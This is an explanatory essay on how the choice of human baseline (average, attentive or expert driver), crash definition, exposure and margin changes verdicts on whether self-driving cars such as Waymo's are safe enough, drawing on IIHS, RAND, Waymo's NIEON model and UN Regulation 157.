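# Choosing the human baseline for judging whether an AI system is safe enough

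## What a human baseline is, and how the choice can change the verdict

A human baseline is the human performance against which people measure an AI system. Companies, regulators and researchers use one to judge whether a system is safe enough to release. They might compare a self-driving car with human drivers, or a program that reads X-rays with radiologists. Human performance is a ready-made standard because no machine is free of failures and every society already tolerates a good deal of human failure.

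According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, a July 2026 news report, everyone agrees that self-driving cars have to do better than a human driver, but proving that they do is harder. This is partly because data is missing, and partly because "a human driver" covers both a sober bus driver at noon and a drunk teenager at two in the morning. A self-driving car can easily be safer than the teenager and more dangerous than the bus driver.

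### The four choices

A claim that a system is safer than a human depends on four choices, often unstated: which human to compare it with, which harmful event to count, what unit of activity to divide the count by, and what margin is enough.

A study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by car insurers, illustrates all four. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared human drivers with Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The human baseline was everyone who drove on the same cities' roads, excluding freeways, between 2021 and 2024, whatever their condition. This is a status-quo baseline, which is the average performance of everyone who now does the task, including the impaired and the careless. The harmful event was a police-reportable crash, meaning one that a reasonable person would report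 to the police, and the unit of activity was the mile. Waymo's vehicles had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Dividing crashes by miles gives a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower.

Counting a different kind of event would have reversed that result. Federal rules at the time required robotaxi companies to report almost any contact, even a scrape, whereas a human driver's crash is counted only if the police file a report. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes in the study, and Teoh and colleagues judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 64 of them. Counting all 372 would give about 7.4 crashes per million miles, nearly twice the human figure. That comparison would be unfair, because people don't report many of their own crashes. Waymo cites a federal estimate on its safety data page that 32% of injury crashes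 are never reported to the police, and the proportion is higher for crashes that damage only property.

The human baseline also depends on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the matching human figure is 3.3. A fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles would look safer than human drivers by that measure, but less safe if it were wrongly compared with 1.9.

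Exposure is the amount of activity in the denominator of a rate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), a paper on measuring deployed AI systems, describes it as the opportunities for an outcome to occur. Without it, a fleet that doubles in size will appear to be getting more dangerous. Waymo publishes its mileage but, as Axios notes, other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate comparable rates for them. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) avoided this problem by looking only at crashes that had happened and comparing the kinds that automated vehicles and human drivers have. Jang could therefore include every company that reports to the federal regulator, but this kind of analysis cannot show whether automated vehicles crash more or less often than people.

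Dividing by miles doesn't make a comparison fair by itself, because some miles are harder to drive than others. A system's operating domain is the set of places, roads and conditions in which its makers intend it to work. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026), a paper on stress-testing autonomous driving, defines it similarly. Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways during the IIHS study, so Teoh and colleagues removed freeway crashes and freeway miles from the human data. The cities in the study also get almost no snow. The results apply only to that operating domain.

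The term "driverless" also needs careful definition. On the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body, a Level 4 vehicle does all the driving within its operating domain and needs no human driver there. A Level 4 car on test may still have a supervisor at the wheel, so researchers separately count driverless miles, those with no human driver in the vehicle. Waymo calls them rider-only miles, though many have no rider either. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes above. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so part of any fall in injury crashes is not due to better driving. Crash counts also depend on how companies fill in federal crash reports. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise, a General Motors company that ended driverless operation in 2023, entered a remote operator. Jang found that a search for "none" alone yields 456 crashes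 from 2021 to 2024, all but one of them Waymo's. Including remote operators adds 120 more, none of them Waymo's.

Crash counts vary by chance even when the driving stays the same, so researchers attach a confidence interval to a rate or a ratio of two rates. This is the range of true values that fit the observed counts at a stated level, usually 95%. Teoh and colleagues put Waymo's overall rate at 0.32 times the human one, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.40, and even the top of that range is a 60% reduction. Their estimate for crashes with cyclists rested on only three events. That rate was 19% higher than the human rate, but the interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could be much lower than the human one or nearly four times as high. More miles give a more precise estimate. Over 271 million miles to June 2026, Waymo counted nine crashes that injured a cyclist, where it would have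 expected 65 from average human drivers.

Even a narrow interval doesn't settle how much safer than humans a system must be. To meet the requirement that engineers and ethicists call positive risk balance, a system only has to cause no more harm overall than the humans in the comparison. A regulator could instead require at most half the harm, or a tenth. A 68% reduction would meet the first of those limits but not the second.

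### One machine, two verdicts

The choice people dispute most is which human to use, and an example with invented figures shows why it matters. Suppose attentive drivers crash once per million miles and drive 95% of all miles, while impaired drivers crash ten times per million miles and drive the other 5%. Over 100 million miles, attentive drivers have 95 crashes and impaired drivers have 50, for a total of 145, or an average of 1.45 per million miles.

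A machine that crashes 1.2 times per million miles would crash 17% less often than the average driver and 20% more often than the attentive driver. Driving it for another billion miles would not settle which comparison to use, because both are accurate.

In general, the average is each group's rate weighted by its share of exposure:

average rate = (share₁ × rate₁) + (share₂ × rate₂) + …

If impaired drivers cover a share *p* of the miles and crash *k* times as often per mile as attentive drivers, who cover the rest, the average crash rate is the attentive rate multiplied by 1 + *p*(*k* − 1). A machine whose rate falls between the attentive rate and the average is safer than the average driver but less safe than an attentive one, so whether it passes depends on the baseline. The choice of baseline doesn't change the verdict for a machine that crashes less often than attentive drivers or more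 often than the average.

How wide the band is depends on how dangerous the impaired drivers are. Levitt and Porter (2001), in *How Dangerous Are Drinking Drivers?*, estimated that drivers with alcohol in their blood are seven times as likely to cause a fatal crash as sober drivers, and legally drunk drivers 13 times. For crashes of all kinds the multiple may be lower. A federal study in Virginia Beach, on which Cannabis Business Times reported, found about four times the sober risk among drivers above the 0.08% legal limit and 12 times at 0.15% or more. Keep the 5% share, put several of these multiples into the example, and the machine's standing against the average changes:

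| Impaired drivers' rate, as a multiple of the attentive rate | Average rate per million miles | Machine at 1.2, against the average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.15 | 4% worse |
| 7 | 1.30 | 8% better |
| 10 | 1.45 | 17% better |
| 13 | 1.60 | 25% better |

The machine is the same in every row, always 20% worse than the attentive driver. Its score against the average improves only because the worst humans get worse. The choices also seem to interact. If drinking raises the risk of fatal crashes more than the risk of dents, counting only fatal crashes widens the gap between the two baselines.

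### Why the shares are hard to measure

Publishing both comparisons is difficult because the attentive driver's crash rate isn't easy to look up. To calculate it from real records, a researcher has to divide the number of crashes that involved no impaired driver by the miles that attentive drivers covered. Police reports give at least a rough idea of which crashes to count, but nobody has a record of those miles. In the example, a researcher who wrongly believed that impaired drivers covered 25% of miles, rather than 5%, would spread the same 95 attentive crashes over 75 million miles. The attentive rate would then appear to be 1.27, and the machine at 1.2 would pass.

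Waymo gives this as its main reason for not publishing a crash-rate comparison with attentive drivers. It adds that people do not always drive attentively. The two groups in the example are two conditions, and a driver can move from one to the other mid-trip by picking up a phone.

Researchers have measured alcohol better than any other impairment, but even those figures are limited. The main American source is the National Roadside Survey, which takes place only about every ten years, according to GAO's *National Roadside Survey* (2018). NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, describes the latest completed round in its *2013-14 National Roadside Study of Alcohol and Drug Use by Drivers*, which sampled volunteers at 300 locations during one two-hour session on a Friday in daytime and four on Friday and Saturday nights. The survey therefore measures the share of volunteers driving at those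 hours who had been drinking, not the share of all miles in a week driven by people who had been drinking. In 2015 the House of Representatives voted to bar federal money for the survey, over concerns that drivers did not believe it was voluntary. *Drinking-and-driving in the United States* (2019), a conference paper, reported that researchers then lacked reliable estimates to compare with the older ones. A 2025 filing, NHTSA's *National Roadside Survey of Alcohol and Drug Prevalence of Road Users*, sought approval for a new round.

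Levitt and Porter found a way to estimate relative risk without data on miles driven, at least for alcohol. In a two-car crash, both drivers are sober, both have been drinking, or only one has. If drinking and sober drivers meet at random on the road, squaring the number of mixed crashes and dividing by the product of the other two numbers cancels out each group's share of traffic. The result is (*k* + 1)²/*k*, which depends only on the relative risk *k*. The method works when crash records include the condition of both drivers, which they do tolerably well for alcohol and much less well for inattention.

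Distraction and fatigue probably matter more to the result, because they are common in crashes. Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016) describes a study that used cameras and sensors in ordinary people's cars. Fatigue, error, impairment or distraction was present in nearly 90% of its 905 crashes. Suppose the other 10% are the crashes of a driver free of all four. The crash rate for such driving would be a ninth of the average if it made up 90% of miles and a fifth if it made up half, which is a wide range for a standard. The four factors also include error, which sober and attentive people commit too, so a baseline that excluded all crashes involving error would describe a driver better than most attentive humans.

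### Four positions on the right human

The disagreement also comes up over single crashes, not just crash rates. On 23 January 2026, a child ran into the street from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. A Waymo braked but hit the child, causing minor injuries. Waymo's defenders argued that a typical human would have hit the child at a higher speed. Phil Koopman, a longtime researcher on self-driving safety, asks whether the car was already going slowly enough for a school drop-off with double-parked cars and a crossing guard. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), a newsletter essay, points out that the crash is a success under the defenders' standard but a failure under Koopman's.

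Some people think the right baseline is the average human, because a system that does less harm than the people now doing the task leaves the public better off. Others prefer an attentive and competent human. British law uses a legal standard of this kind, the "careful and competent driver", and Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) uses a computed model of an attentive driver, which Waymo calls NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on conflict). A stricter baseline is the professional or expert. People who favor it argue that a robotaxi carries paying passengers and so should meet the standard of a bus driver. Some critics think no human comparison is sufficient. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but "still an unlivable standard".

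These camps overlap. Teoh and colleagues used the average driver as the baseline, but they say it is equally legitimate to ask how well a human could drive, and they warn that a lower crash rate than humans' does not make a deployment "safe". Waymo also publishes comparisons of its record with the average driver's, but it bases its claim to be safe enough on a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable for a stated use.

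## The case for the average human

The argument for the average human starts with the effect of replacing human drivers. If robotaxis drive a million miles that people would otherwise have driven, the change in crashes is a million times the difference between the robotaxis' crash rate per mile and that of the drivers they replaced. If those drivers are a representative sample of everyone on the road, their crash rate is the average rate, which includes crashes by drunk drivers.

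The hypothetical machine from the earlier example crashes less often than the average driver but more often than an attentive one. Over 100 million miles, it would have 120 crashes, compared with 145 for average drivers. A regulator who kept it off the road because it was worse than an attentive driver would be accepting 25 extra crashes, and the possibility of better human driving would not help the people hurt in them.

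Waymo says it compares its cars with all local drivers because it wants to know how its driving changes the status quo. It calls this the most basic question researchers ask about a new vehicle technology, such as electronic stability control or automatic emergency braking.

The argument works only if the replaced drivers are a fair sample. A service that mostly drives people home from bars replaces driving that is worse than average, and one that mostly takes customers from sober taxi drivers probably replaces driving that is better.

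### Precedent and data

The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents the highway safety offices of the American states, also appeals to precedent. In its July 2026 statement, *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often*, its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, said that "progress, not perfection, must be the standard", as it had been for seat belts, airbags and automatic emergency braking. Researchers do tend to judge such measures by their overall effect. For example, *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, June 2026) estimated how many lives better crash-test performance had saved, without comparing the cars to an ideal one.

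Seat belts and emergency braking are a weaker precedent than they seem, because they leave the same person at the wheel. A careful driver who buys a car with stability control still drives carefully and gains some protection. If that driver switches to the machine in the example, their crash rate rises from one per million miles to 1.2. The switch makes that driver less safe even though the public as a whole benefits, which seldom happens with a seat belt.

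Adkins was also arguing against requiring perfection, which few people who want a stricter baseline ask for. They mostly want the machine to match a sober driver who is watching the road. Adkins's argument therefore doesn't show that matching the average driver is enough.

The average driver's crash rate can be measured. American states record police-reported crashes and total miles driven, so outsiders can check the human side of the comparison. Waymo says that no public source gives both crashes and miles for taxi or ride-hailing drivers, and a crash rate for sober drivers can't be calculated either, because their mileage isn't recorded separately. Measurability is a good reason to publish the comparison with the average driver, but it has no bearing on whether beating the average is sufficient. Outsiders can also check the full comparison only where the automated vehicles' mileage is public,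 and the IIHS says no national rule requires that.

The average human crash rate depends on where people drive. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, on the kinds of streets its cars use. A fleet with three such crashes per million miles would have 55% fewer than the average driver in San Francisco and 54% more than the average driver in Phoenix. Some of the gap between the cities may come from differences in how many crashes people report. Waymo weights the local rates by where its cars drive and advises against using a national average. That fits the status-quo argument, since a robotaxi replaces local drivers.

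### "The Enemy of Good"

So far the argument has treated the machine's crash rate as fixed. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American policy institute, studied what happens if the machine keeps improving after its release. They compared allowing self-driving cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. All three policies use the average human as the baseline and differ only in the margin. The study still bears on the choice of baseline because a stricter baseline works like a larger margin. In the invented example, matching the attentive driver means beating the average by 31%.

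In the 500 scenarios Kalra and Groves ran, waiting to release autonomous vehicles never led to fewer deaths in the long term. In the short term, releasing them early saved more lives in nearly all conditions, according to the passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017).

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles driven in the US after 40 years, saving 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040 and reach 80% of miles in 30 years, because buyers trust them sooner. They save 580,000 lives.

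Very little of that difference comes from the 10% margin at the start, so the argument for releasing a slightly safer car depends mostly on the expectation that it will become much safer. From 2040 onward the cars are nearly perfect in both scenarios, but many more of them are on the road in the first. At the 2016 toll of about 37,000 deaths a year, cars that are 10% safer and drive 5% of all miles would save about 185 lives a year, compared with more than 26,000 for cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles.

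That makes the assumptions about improvement and uptake crucial, but the model does not supply them. The user enters how fast automated cars spread, how their safety changes, how much extra driving they cause and whether older ones can be upgraded, and the model calculates the resulting deaths (Kalra and Groves, 2017, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*). Agreement across 500 scenarios shows that the result holds for the values tried, but it is not evidence that the real values are among them.

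Improvement can stall if companies stop trying once they meet the standard. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raised this drawback of the average-driver standard, under which makers might build cars only as safe as the rule requires.

The assumption that improvement needs mass deployment now looks doubtful too. Kalra and Groves accepted that waiting might lead to few or no additional deaths if cars could improve quickly without widespread use, but they thought this implausible. Waymo's cars seem to have improved in roughly this way. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites a study that found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, a distance Americans collectively drive in about 70 seconds. This is one company, working in a few cities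 with mild weather, and the figure covers injuries and not deaths. It also doesn't make waiting the better policy, since even with quick improvement, RAND found roughly a tie between waiting and deploying early. But it does suggest that asking for a large margin may lead to fewer additional deaths than the headline figures imply.

### Knowing that the car is better

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) raises probably the most serious problem with the RAND analysis, which is that Kalra and Groves assumed everyone knows how safe the cars are on the day of release. In practice a company has only an estimate with wide error bars, so a car it expects to be 10% safer than a human might turn out to be more dangerous.

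A 10% margin is very hard to verify, though large margins can be confirmed much sooner. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads. For a fleet whose true rate is 10% lower, the 95% confidence interval would exclude the human rate only after about 300 deaths, or some 30 billion miles. That is more than a hundred times the distance Waymo had driven without a human driver by June 2026. If a regulator made Kalra and Groves's 10% rule law, it could not tell before release which cars met it.

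Koopman and Wagner would let companies release a system before it is proven safe, because most of the proof can only come from use. They would require the company to have a reasonable expectation of safety, to have tested as far as is practicable and followed sound engineering practice, and to commit to tracking near misses and fixing their causes before people die. They also rule out setting a low bar at the start on the promise that later updates will fix the bugs. This keeps the RAND argument for early release but obliges companies to make the improvement that was only a forecast in the RAND model.

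The RAND result also depends on the public putting up with the crashes that do happen. Kalra told RAND that a backlash against even a relatively safe car "could grind the industry to a halt", which might cost the most lives of all. Kalra thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect. The report itself also ends by suggesting a middle ground, so people who cite it for releasing cars as soon as they beat the average are going further than its authors did. (Kalra's spouse was then president of Nuro, a self-driving company. RAND disclosed this and said it had no influence on the work.)

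Some critics reject the statistical argument altogether. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025) quotes an author of *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*, who says that a drug trial with as many deaths and injuries as self-driving tests have had would surely have been halted. The comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because patients die in many drug trials, and the decision to stop one usually depends on whether patients on the drug do worse than those without it, which is a status-quo comparison. The analogy supports a stronger objection about consent, since pedestrians, unlike trial patients, do not agree to share a street with a test vehicle.

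### Drunk drivers and old cars

The usual objection to the average is that it is too easy to beat. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, accepts that an automated vehicle should be at least as safe as the average driver, but points out that national crash rates include drunk and distracted driving. A defender of the average can reply that these drivers are part of real traffic, and that excluding them from the baseline also excludes the crashes a machine would most easily prevent.

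How much the objection matters depends on how far the machine outperforms the average human. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is about 18% of the average human rate. For drunk drivers to account for all of that gap, attentive drivers would also have to crash at 18% of the average rate. That isn't believable, because if drunk drivers cover 5% of miles, they would need to crash about 92 times as often as attentive ones. If they crash 13 times as often, which is Levitt and Porter's estimate for legally drunk drivers in fatal crashes, they would need to cover 38% of all miles.

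Distraction and fatigue are harder to dismiss. Waymo's 18% falls within the range calculated earlier from Virginia Tech's crash data, which was a ninth to a fifth of the average rate. But that range is for drivers who also never make a mistake.

The effect of old cars is easier to test for, because insurers know the model year of the vehicles they cover. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of third-party liability claims, which other people make against a vehicle's insurer. The first covered 3.8 million driverless miles and, according to Waymo, found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers and no injury claims. The second, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, covered 25.3 million miles and added a baseline of human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021.

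| Human baseline | Reduction in property damage claims | Reduction in injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 88% | 92% |
| Drivers of 2018–2021 vehicles | 86% | 90% |

The baselines behind the two rows differ quite a bit, though the rows look almost the same because Waymo's margin is so large. The percentages imply that drivers of newer vehicles had about 14% fewer property claims per mile than drivers in general, and about 20% fewer injury claims. A machine with claim rates 10% below the overall average would therefore have higher rates than the newer vehicles, by about 5% for property damage and 13% for injuries. The objection weakens the idea that "just better than average" is good enough much more than it weakens Waymo's record.

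The injury result rests on only two injury claims. Chance alone could produce a count that low when the true expectation was as high as seven, so the reduction against newer vehicles might be nearer 64% than 90%. The newer-vehicle baseline also can't separate the car's effect on risk from its owner's. People who buy recent models may drive more carefully, and some of them still drive drunk. Jang warns that each software release and each new city changes the risk, so a rate from past miles may not apply to future miles.

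### Extra traffic

The crash rate per mile can fall while the number of crashes rises, if self-driving cars lead to enough extra driving. Robotaxis travel empty between fares, and people may take cheap rides when they would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home.

Suppose *m* robotaxi miles replace each human mile, and the robotaxi crashes at a fraction *r* of the human rate. Crashes are then multiplied by *m* × *r*, so the total rises only when *m* is greater than 1/*r*. With *r* at 18%, the limit is 1/0.18, or about 5.6 robotaxi miles for every human mile replaced.

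Waymo gives a different answer, saying its service would have to increase total miles driven by "over 80%" to cause a net increase in crashes, which it considers unrealistic. But 80% is roughly the reduction in its crash rate. The traffic growth needed to cancel the benefit depends on how much human driving robotaxis replace. It is about 456% if they replace all the human driving in a city, but only 4.6% if they replace 1% of it, so Waymo's figure is much too low in the first case and much too high in the second. The ratio per replaced mile avoids this confusion because it doesn't depend on the size of the fleet.

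Real ratios appear to be well under 5.6. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, 'Waymo' Empty Miles* (2026) found that about 43–45% of Waymo's miles in California since mid-2025 were driven without a passenger. Each passenger mile therefore takes about 1.8 miles of driving, before counting any trips that people would not otherwise have made by car. Studies of human ride-hailing include those trips. CU Denver's *Ride-hailing increases vehicle miles traveled* (2018) reports that ride-hailing increased the miles driven for its passengers in Denver by 83%, a ratio of 1.83. Planetizen's *Ride-Hailing Drastically Increases Vehicle Miles Traveled* gives higher estimates of 97% in Chicago, 118% in San Francisco and 157% in Boston.

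The San Francisco figure means 2.18 miles driven for each mile replaced. Applied to robotaxis with different safety margins, it gives these results:

| Reduction in crashes per mile | Break-even ratio | Change in total crashes at a ratio of 2.18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 96% more |
| 50% | 2.0 | 9% more |
| 68% | 3.1 | 30% fewer |
| 82% | 5.6 | 61% fewer |

Extra traffic on this scale would cancel about a quarter of Waymo's benefit, which would still be large. With the same extra traffic, a car that just passes RAND's 10% test would nearly double the crashes from the travel it replaces. These estimates are rough because they ignore the risks of walking and cycling and assume that busier streets don't change anyone's crash rate. Pooled rides would also lower the ratio.

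A better reply for Waymo is that its service today resembles human ride-hailing. If a robotaxi trip replaces an Uber trip with about as much empty driving, the ratio is close to one and the extra traffic mostly disappears. But then the robotaxi is replacing an Uber driver, so the average driver is no longer the status quo for that trip.

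## The case for the attentive driver

A robotaxi may replace an Uber driver who is rested and watching the road, or one who is looking at a phone for the next fare. People who favor an attentive baseline would compare the robotaxi with the attentive driver, even where distracted drivers are more common. A computer can't get drunk or be distracted by a text message, so outperforming a population that includes drunk and distracted drivers is weak evidence of how well it responds when another car pulls out in front of it.

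Waymo's researchers accept much of this argument. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues wrote that drivers in severe crashes are often distracted, drowsy or intoxicated, so doing slightly better than those drivers is a low goal. The researchers also expected a harder target to keep their system improving, which would help with RAND's worry that companies might settle for average performance.

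Nobody records the miles that attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be measured directly. Goodall proposed estimating a crash rate for careful driving from cameras and sensors in ordinary cars, leaving out risky behavior such as phone use. Scanlon and colleagues doubt that this works, because people who put down a phone tend to find another distraction. Instead of estimating a crash rate, Waymo computes what an attentive driver would do in one particular situation. A company can run that comparison in simulation before release, without waiting for millions of miles of driving. However, Waymo says that the always-attentive driver in this comparison "simply does not exist in the human population".

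### How NIEON reacts

NIEON, Waymo's attentive-driver model, has one part that decides when to respond and another that decides what to do.

Traditional methods assigned drivers a fixed response time, such as 1.25 seconds for brake lights. Real drivers respond faster when danger develops faster, so *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a model based on surprise. Suppose a driver is following another car on a clear freeway and expects it to keep going. If the lead car's brake lights come on for no visible reason, they are the first evidence against that expectation, and the model measures response time from that moment. If the two cars were approaching a red light, the driver would expect the brake lights, so the model would not start timing from them.

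The evidence then builds up as the car ahead grows larger in the driver's view. The researchers mark a second moment, when its image is expanding at 0.05 radians per second and the driver can be sure of closing in on it. The time between the two moments is called the ramp-up time, and it predicts the response:

response time = 0.63 seconds + 0.47 × ramp-up time

The model driver responds after 0.63 seconds if the danger is obvious at once, and after 1.10 seconds if the evidence takes a second to build up. A car at 30 mph travels about 48 feet in 1.10 seconds.

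These numbers come from 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes in SHRP2, an American study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. The researchers marked the key moments by hand from video, and left out 14 events in which the driver had looked away and one in which the driver was sleepy. The sample is small, and ramp-up time explains only about 30% of the variation in response times. Attentive drivers' response times evidently vary a good deal in similar situations, but NIEON uses a single response time for each situation.

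The researchers also checked the formula against average response times from four driving-simulator studies. It predicted 0.94 seconds for the fastest-developing situation, where drivers averaged 1.04, and 2.36 seconds for the slowest, where they averaged 3.16. The predicted time was shorter than the drivers' average in three of the four studies, so if anything the formula seems to set a demanding standard.

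Waymo partly decides how demanding NIEON is. The company uses it as a pass mark in its own tests and, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), adjusts its strictness by changing the model driver's response time. The constant in the response-time formula is smaller for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles, so the model driver reacts to them sooner.

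When the response time is up, the simulation tries three maneuvers: braking in a straight line, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right. It discards any swerve that would leave the road or hit something fixed, such as a sign or a raised curb. Another rule, which made no difference in the Arizona study, limits swerving behind a crossing car that might stop in the way. Braking reaches 8.3 meters per second squared, roughly 85% of gravitational acceleration, in about 0.3 seconds. Waymo took the braking and swerving limits largely from what people did in real crashes and near-crashes.

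### Replaying fatal crashes in Arizona

Scanlon and colleagues tested NIEON on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo was already running a driverless taxi service. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of the 107 fatal crashes there between 2008 and 2017, using police reports and other records, without knowing that Waymo would use the results. Waymo excluded vehicles and roads unlike those of its service, which left 72 crashes to replay. It then replaced one driver at a time with its software, running 91 simulations in total.

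In 52 of these, the software replaced the driver who had made the first unexpected move, such as running a red light. It avoided all 52 crashes by not making that move. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. Three of those crashes were unavoidable because another vehicle hit the car from behind, and the software avoided 20 more without any emergency maneuver, for example by slowing down early. The remaining 16 conflicts required hard braking or a swerve, and NIEON was applied only to these.

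The model driver prevented 10 of the 16 crashes (62.5%) and cut the estimated risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software prevented 12 (75%) and cut the risk by 93%. All six crashes that the model driver failed to prevent involved someone turning left across its path, and in three of them it had not started to respond before impact.

Waymo's lead therefore consists of two crashes at intersections and softer impacts in a few others. Human drivers had caused every crash in the set, so the test also couldn't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make. Koopman raised this problem in his 2022 post *The NIEON Driver Benchmark and the Two-Sided Coin for AV safety*. He praised the choice of an attentive driver because it ends the argument about whether the human is a tired 16-year-old or a rested chauffeur, but he said that good reactions are only half of safety and that the other half is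 avoiding blunders people would be unlikely to make.

The result also describes software from 2022, and later publications haven't added much to it. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) presented the study at an SAE conference in April, with the same 16 conflicts and the same percentages. Waymo has also worked on the underlying theory. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) proposed ways to compute surprise, which could replace marking it by hand. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) is a broader model of how people avoid collisions, but Waymo employed four of its authors and paid for part of the work. NIEON still lacks an outside test on a large set of real emergencies.

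### The driver models in UN Regulation 157

Researchers have run such a test, on a small scale, for the driver models in United Nations Regulation 157. According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved the regulation in 2021, and it was the first for a system that takes over driving completely for part of a trip. It applies to automated lane keeping, mainly on highways. The system has to limit risk at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver could, and the regulation includes two driver models as a guide to which crashes such a driver could prevent. The models cover three situations: another car cuts in, a car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes.

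In Performance model 1, the driver doesn't react to a cut-in until the other car has strayed more than 0.375 meters from the center of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to apply the brakes, a fixed delay of 1.15 seconds, and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. Braking reaches 7.6 meters per second squared after 0.6 seconds. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, notes that NIEON brakes similarly but can also steer.

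Performance model 2 predicts both cars' paths and brakes in proportion to the danger. It slows at up to 4 meters per second squared when a risk is developing and at up to 6 when a crash is close. It can't steer, either.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared both models with real drivers in 38 near-crashes from SHRP2, each caused by a car cutting in. They removed the human driver's reaction, kept the car at a constant speed from the moment the driver had reacted, and let one of the models take over. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 near-crashes would have been crashes.

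Performance model 1 braked later than the human driver in 27 of the 34 events in which it reacted, typically by half a second, and it crashed three times where the human driver had not. In each crash the other car was moving sideways quickly, which is when a fixed delay does the most harm. A car drifting sideways at 1.5 meters per second moves about 1.7 meters, or roughly half a lane, during the model's 1.15-second delay.

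Performance model 2 never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, typically by 0.7 seconds. In one event it braked for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues suspect that the model reacts to small sideways movements that a competent driver would ignore.

The models are compared only with people in near-crashes, who by definition didn't crash, but this selection probably matters little because only three of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, so they were not an elite group. The sample did exclude distracted drivers, and the 38 cut-ins are not evidence of how the models behave in the other two situations. Still, a system that only matched Performance model 1 could crash where fairly ordinary people didn't, while judging a system by Performance model 2 might mean blaming it for crashes that no human could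 have prevented.

The study also found that about 63% of the human drivers began braking while the other car was still entirely in its own lane, compared with 35% for Performance model 1. Ordinary drivers, then, were often acting on what they thought was about to happen.

### The Santa Monica crash

Anticipation became the main issue after the Santa Monica crash of 23 January 2026. At about 8:30 that morning, a Waymo dropped off a passenger on Pearl Street, at the stop sign in front of an elementary school, then turned left onto 24th Street with no one inside. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal board that investigates transport accidents, uses video from the school and the car to describe what happened next.

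A nine-year-old girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the oncoming lane, moved to the front of it and hurried across the road through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo, traveling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, walked to the curb and reported minor injuries that did not require an ambulance. Police said she had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

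Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* said that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. It also said that the company's peer-reviewed model predicted a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo called the difference a demonstration of its safety benefit.

The 14 mph figure is plausible. If both drivers braked equally hard, the car would have to start braking only about a quarter of a second before the human to account for the gap between 14 and 6 mph. However, peer reviewers assessed the model but not this use of it, and Waymo's statement doesn't include the assumed response time. The Robot Report pointed out that the figure was hard to verify because Waymo had not released video.

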